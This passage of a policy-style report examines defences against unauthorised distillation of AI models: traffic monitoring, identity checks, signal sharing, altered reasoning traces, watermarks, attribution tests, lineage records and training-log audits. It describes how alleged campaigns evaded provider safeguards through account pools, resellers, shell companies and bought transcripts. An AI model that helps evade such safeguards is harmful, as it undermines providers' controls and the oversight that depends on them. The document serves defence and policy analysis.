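2. Subtly alter replies to suspected distillers, so that they gain less from training on them.
3. Share intelligence, so that model providers, cloud platforms and companies that resell access to several models can connect activity spread across all of them.

Anthropic listed four similar defences in February: detection, intelligence sharing, stricter checks on some types of account, and changes that make Claude's outputs less useful for training.

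### Monitoring queries and checking identities

A single distillation query can look like ordinary work. A request for careful data analysis, in Anthropic's example, becomes suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic therefore uses classifiers to detect patterns across many requests. The agencies also suggest checking whether an account's usage fits its subscription.

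Finding such patterns requires stored traffic. According to rud.is, a security blog, in its summary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this reason. Some customers had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. Thirty days may be enough to spot a distillation campaign but not to investigate a finished student model, which its developers could release months after collecting the replies. For that, the provider would have to keep suspicious traffic for longer.

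Most of the evidence on how well monitoring works comes from Anthropic, and it is mixed. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model. But when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, according to Anthropic's September report. Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba imply that at least 122 million exchanges came after the period covered by its June letter, unless Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

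*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the public reports that current monitoring of related queries probably detects campaigns only in hindsight. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts and act against all the accounts together.

Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported country. This makes fake accounts more expensive, but it identifies only the person who opens the account. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The people using that service may have been genuine customers, so checking their identities would not have revealed who was collecting the replies. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought transcripts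 from data vendors, so it needed no account to get them.

A's provider sees none of the traffic when B is distilled. B's developers could watch for distillation if they sell access to B, but they would have little reason to tell A's provider.

### Sharing signals between companies

One company's logs may show only part of a campaign. Anthropic says that Z.AI collected solutions to cybersecurity problems from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. The other company's logs would have contained the solutions, while Anthropic's would have contained the grading. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so information about one campaign can help expose another, though shared accounts also make it harder to tell who sent a particular request.

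Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In April, Axios reported that the White House also intended to tell American companies about the tactics used in these campaigns. The White House planned to help companies coordinate and develop best practices too, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

None of the providers that share signals has published how many campaigns sharing has uncovered or how often it has led to mistakes. A company that one provider wrongly flags could lose access to several providers' models at once, so shared signals need to be more reliable than those a provider uses only internally.

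Sharing could cover the second hop, from B to C, if B's provider took part. It wouldn't help if B were an open model that anyone can download, because no provider would receive C's queries.

### Making outputs less useful for training

A provider can also try to make its replies less useful for training without making them worse for readers. Most such methods alter the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its answer, because student models learn a lot from it. Many providers already show customers a summary instead of the full trace. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also had a smaller Claude model paraphrase much of the text between tool calls.

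Anthropic tested its summaries by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts. According to rud.is, the summaries clearly reduced these models' gains in coding and cyber tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust".

Antidistillation sampling changes the trace as the teacher writes it, steering the teacher towards tokens that should harm a student. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, put the drop in accuracy at about 20% for the teacher and about 40% for the student. The student's drop could shrink to a few percent when they assumed a more persistent copier, so a provider that tests the method only against a careless one may overestimate its protection. The teacher's lower accuracy also affects honest users, who have to ask again when a reply is wrong.

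Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, measured how two of these defences affect the text that users read. The two were antidistillation sampling and their own method, which deletes influential sentences from a finished trace. They applied both to a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on two sets of mathematics problems, and another model rated the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness.

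| Defence | Trace quality, MATH | Teacher accuracy, MATH | Trace quality, GSM8K | Teacher accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.62 | 54.7% | 4.89 | 88.9% |
| Antidistillation sampling, lightest | 4.44 | 53.8% | 3.04 | 38.6% |
| Antidistillation sampling, heaviest | 2.97 | 40.2% | 1.35 | 11.4% |
| Deleted sentences, lightest | 4.34 | 54.7% | 4.68 | 88.9% |
| Deleted sentences, heaviest | 2.56 | 54.7% | 1.06 | 88.9% |

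Deleting sentences does not affect accuracy because the teacher has already written its answer. But users need the working to check the answer, and the heaviest setting leaves little of that working.

It is unclear how much antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher model's accuracy. Two groups tested it at similar strengths, using the same teacher and the same school-level maths problems (GSM8K). Libon and colleagues measured an accuracy of at least 70%, while Hartman and colleagues measured less than 40%. The groups may have scored answers differently.

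Trace rewriting has the best published results. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used a second model to rewrite each of the teacher's traces so that it kept its meaning and answer but was poor training data for student models. Student accuracy fell by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one test and 22% on the other.

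The 7-billion-parameter teacher improved because the rewriting model, which had 120 billion parameters, corrected its mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting, so it shouldn't expect the same improvement. It would also have to pay for a second model to process every reply.

Javaheri and colleagues found that further training after distillation can cancel much of the effect of two defences, antidistillation sampling and the summaries that leading providers use. They also think even a 10% loss of teacher performance would be too much for a commercial service.

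The main objection is that honest customers often need the same material as distillers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a proof and would be harmed if any step were missing. Hartman and colleagues warn that summaries can introduce errors and hide important reasoning. The agencies would limit altered replies to suspected distillers, which protects most customers. But customers the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing why.

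Refusing requests in one sensitive area has narrower drawbacks. Anthropic says Z.AI gave up on distilling Claude Fable's cyber abilities because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.AI then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, which it considered less well protected. The safeguards worked for Fable but moved at least part of the campaign to other models.

Altering A's outputs so that B learns less from them doesn't reveal who copied A. It could still weaken distillation from B to C, even if nobody investigates, because B would have less of A's capability to pass on. B's developers could reverse this by improving B before distilling it into C, and no experiment has tested whether the effect reaches C.

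### Testing the finished model

A watermark check needs the cooperation of whoever holds the secret key, but anyone who can collect replies from the suspect model and its possible teachers can run a text-based attribution test. If the suspect model's developers sell access to it, neither test needs their cooperation.

Watermarking also requires a provider to act in advance. As Jang and colleagues point out, a watermark can't protect outputs that someone collected before the provider introduced it. An attribution test can be run on a model after its release, even if the provider took no precautions.

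Both can work after one distillation. The test by te Lintelo and colleagues detected a watermark in about 80% of a student's texts and wrongly flagged only 1.3% to 1.4% of texts from control students.

Ma and colleagues planted a different kind of mark by rewriting 10% of the teacher's traces to link a secret trigger to a particular response. With 20 test questions, they detected the mark in at least 99% of trials on each of three students and had false alarms in at most 2% of trials on unmarked students. An older method they tried for comparison flagged unmarked students in more than three-quarters of trials with only five questions. These rates come from questioning the same few students repeatedly, so they don't measure what share of unrelated models the test would wrongly flag.

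At the second hop, all of these tests work only if the evidence passes through B to C. An ordinary watermark would probably be too faint to detect in C, and an attribution test would probably identify B. Ma and colleagues' mark might not reach C, because it appears only in response to the trigger, which B's developers would have no reason to include in their prompts. Liu and colleagues say their sentence-tracing method can only partly separate the contributions of several teachers, even when all of them taught the same student directly.

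### How far to trust an alarm

If $\pi$ is the share of tested models that were distilled, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 models, 50 of which learned from the teacher in question. With a true-positive rate of 65% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the auditor would get about 32 true alarms and 10 false ones. Chang and colleagues measured these rates for their watermark test after one hop, when the key used three preceding tokens. Nobody has measured detection after two hops, so the second row below is hypothetical and assumes that the extra hop cuts the true-positive rate to 10%.

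| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Distilled models missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop, 65% detected | About 32 | About 10 | About 18 | 77% |
| Two hops, 10% detected (hypothetical) | 5 | About 10 | 45 | 34% |

In the first case, an alarm would justify a closer investigation, though about one in four alarms would be false. In the second, most alarms would flag innocent developers, and the test would miss nine out of ten distilled models. Passing the test would also be weak evidence that a model was not distilled, because 4.6% of the models that passed would be distilled, compared with 5% of all models tested.

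Other evidence can make the alarms more reliable. Suppose traffic logs and published records first narrowed the list to 100 models, including all 50 distilled ones. The hypothetical two-hop test would still give 5 true alarms but only about 0.5 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be correct. It would still miss 45 distilled models, and catching more of them would require a more sensitive test.

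### Records of what went into a model

A lineage record lists the datasets and models that a developer used. It can cover both distillation steps, because C's record can list B and B's can list A, and it doesn't require any trace to survive in C's behaviour. However, it relies on the developer to report these sources accurately.

A signed manifest makes such a record harder to change later. The developer computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can then check that the files haven't changed since the developer signed the list. But the signature doesn't show that the record is true or complete. The start-up in the imagined chain could sign its 50,000 replies without mentioning company A, and every check would pass.

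An AI bill of materials is a list of a system's components in a standard format, including datasets, models, versions and licences. Two common formats for software, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and data. If each developer published one and linked it to the records of its sources, a program could follow the chain from C to A. It could also flag conflicting licences, which Jewitt and colleagues had to look for by reconstructing supply chains themselves. However, the program could not detect a missing component, because it would have no record that the component was used.

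Official guidance on training data already recommends some basic provenance controls. The NSA, CISA and FBI issued it in May 2025 with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The guidance recommends that developers document how they intend to use data, validate it on collection and verify its hashes in storage and in transit, according to JD Supra's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance*. These steps protect a dataset from tampering, but a dataset made up entirely of A's replies could still pass all the hash checks.

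The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary has a section on synthetic data, where providers name the AI models that generated it. B's developers would have to name A to fill in that section honestly.

Several gaps remain at the second hop. If B is never on the EU market, its developers don't have to publish anything. If they made B by lightly fine-tuning an open model, they may not count as its provider, because the Commission's guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. The question about synthetic data covers only data that a provider created or had someone create for it, so if C's developers found B's replies in a public collection, they might list only the collection's name.

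### Proving what a model was trained on

Researchers have proposed ways to check such records against the model itself, under names such as proof of learning and proof of training data. A typical scheme works like this:

1. During training, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records the data used in each interval. Publishing hashes of these records prevents later changes.
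2. An auditor picks some intervals at random and repeats the training, starting from the saved weights and using the recorded data.
3. If the result closely matches the next set of saved weights, the record for that interval is probably accurate.

If the developer falsified the records for 30 of 1,000 intervals, an auditor who repeated 50 intervals at random would have about a 79% chance of picking at least one false record. The auditor has to allow small differences between the repeated training and the records, because computers round numbers differently, and researchers have used this leeway to forge proofs under some early schemes. Repeating even a small part of a leading model's training would also be expensive.

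A successful check shows which text the developer used but not who wrote it. If the start-up recorded A's replies as its own staff's work, the repeated training would still match perfectly. To find the real author, the auditor would have to compare the text with A's logs. The two companies could exchange hashes instead of the replies themselves, which would reveal exact copies without exposing other customers' conversations. Rewritten replies would have different hashes, so the auditor would need the original files as well.

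An audit of C's training logs would find B's replies but nothing from A, so the auditor would also need B's logs. In principle, audits can trace a chain of any length, but each hop requires another developer's records.

Logs can also be incomplete without intent to deceive. For nearly a year, Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous biology did not block requests from vendors who supply human feedback. According to rud.is, the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic could still review stored transcripts afterwards, but a small start-up with less storage and fewer staff might have none to review.

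### The controls and the five routes

In this table, "measured" means researchers have published results, "reported" means a provider describes success without publishing its data, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the control works.

| Control | Resellers | Rewriting or mixing | Intermediate model | Relabelled licences | Forgotten origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and identity checks | Finds some campaigns (reported) | Finds only the original queries (inferred) | First hop only (inferred) | No help (inferred) | No help (inferred) |
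| Shared signals | Supports some attributions (reported) | Finds only the original queries (inferred) | Second hop only if B's provider takes part (inferred) | No help (inferred) | No help (inferred) |
| Watermark checks | Work if most training text is marked (measured) | Much weaker (measured) | Probably fail beyond B (inferred) | Work whatever the label (inferred) | Find the mark but not the path (inferred) |
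| Attribution tests | Work if the teacher is a candidate (measured) | Work on some paraphrases (measured) | Probably name B (inferred) | Work whatever the label (inferred) | Name a teacher but not the path (inferred) |
| Published lineage records | Help if the student's developer discloses the source (inferred) | Help if the developer discloses the source (inferred) | Both hops, if both developers disclose (inferred) | Reveal mismatched labels (measured) | Reveal many links, with gaps (measured) |
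| Audits of training logs | Find copied replies (inferred) | Find mixed-in replies, but can miss rewritten ones (inferred) | Both hops, with both developers' logs (inferred) | Show which files the developer used (inferred) | Find copies if the teacher's logs survive (inferred) |

The watermark and attribution results under "Resellers" come from student models that researchers trained directly on a teacher's text. These results should apply to resold access as long as the reseller passes on the replies unchanged. Every entry for intermediate models is inferred.

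### When a developer doesn't cooperate

First-hop controls and developers' records complement each other because they cover different parts of the chain. A's provider can record that someone collected A's replies, but it can't track them after they leave its servers. Developers' records start when the replies arrive as training data, and can show which model was trained on them and which model was then trained on that model's outputs.

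Comparing A's logs with B's record could also expose a false entry in B's record, or show that a suspicious burst of queries in A's logs came from an honest customer testing a product.

In the imagined chain, the start-up could refuse to share its records. An investigator might still match the start-up's published replies to A's model, but that wouldn't show how the start-up got A's replies, what share of B's training they made up, or whether anyone there knew about A's terms. Those facts could decide whether the start-up broke a contract and whether a court would consider B materially dependent on A.

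Even without deliberate refusals, few chains would have complete records today. About 7% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets. If B and C were typical Hugging Face models and their developers decided independently, both would declare their datasets in about 0.5% of cases. The true figure may be higher, because developers who document their own work may also prefer well-documented sources.

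A refusal is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since honest companies also keep their training data secret. A court or regulator could demand the records, but only from a developer within its jurisdiction that had kept them. Hosting sites and large customers could also apply pressure by declining models without a lineage record. This would probably work better on the university group, which wants people to use its model, than on the start-up, which could publish its dataset anonymously.
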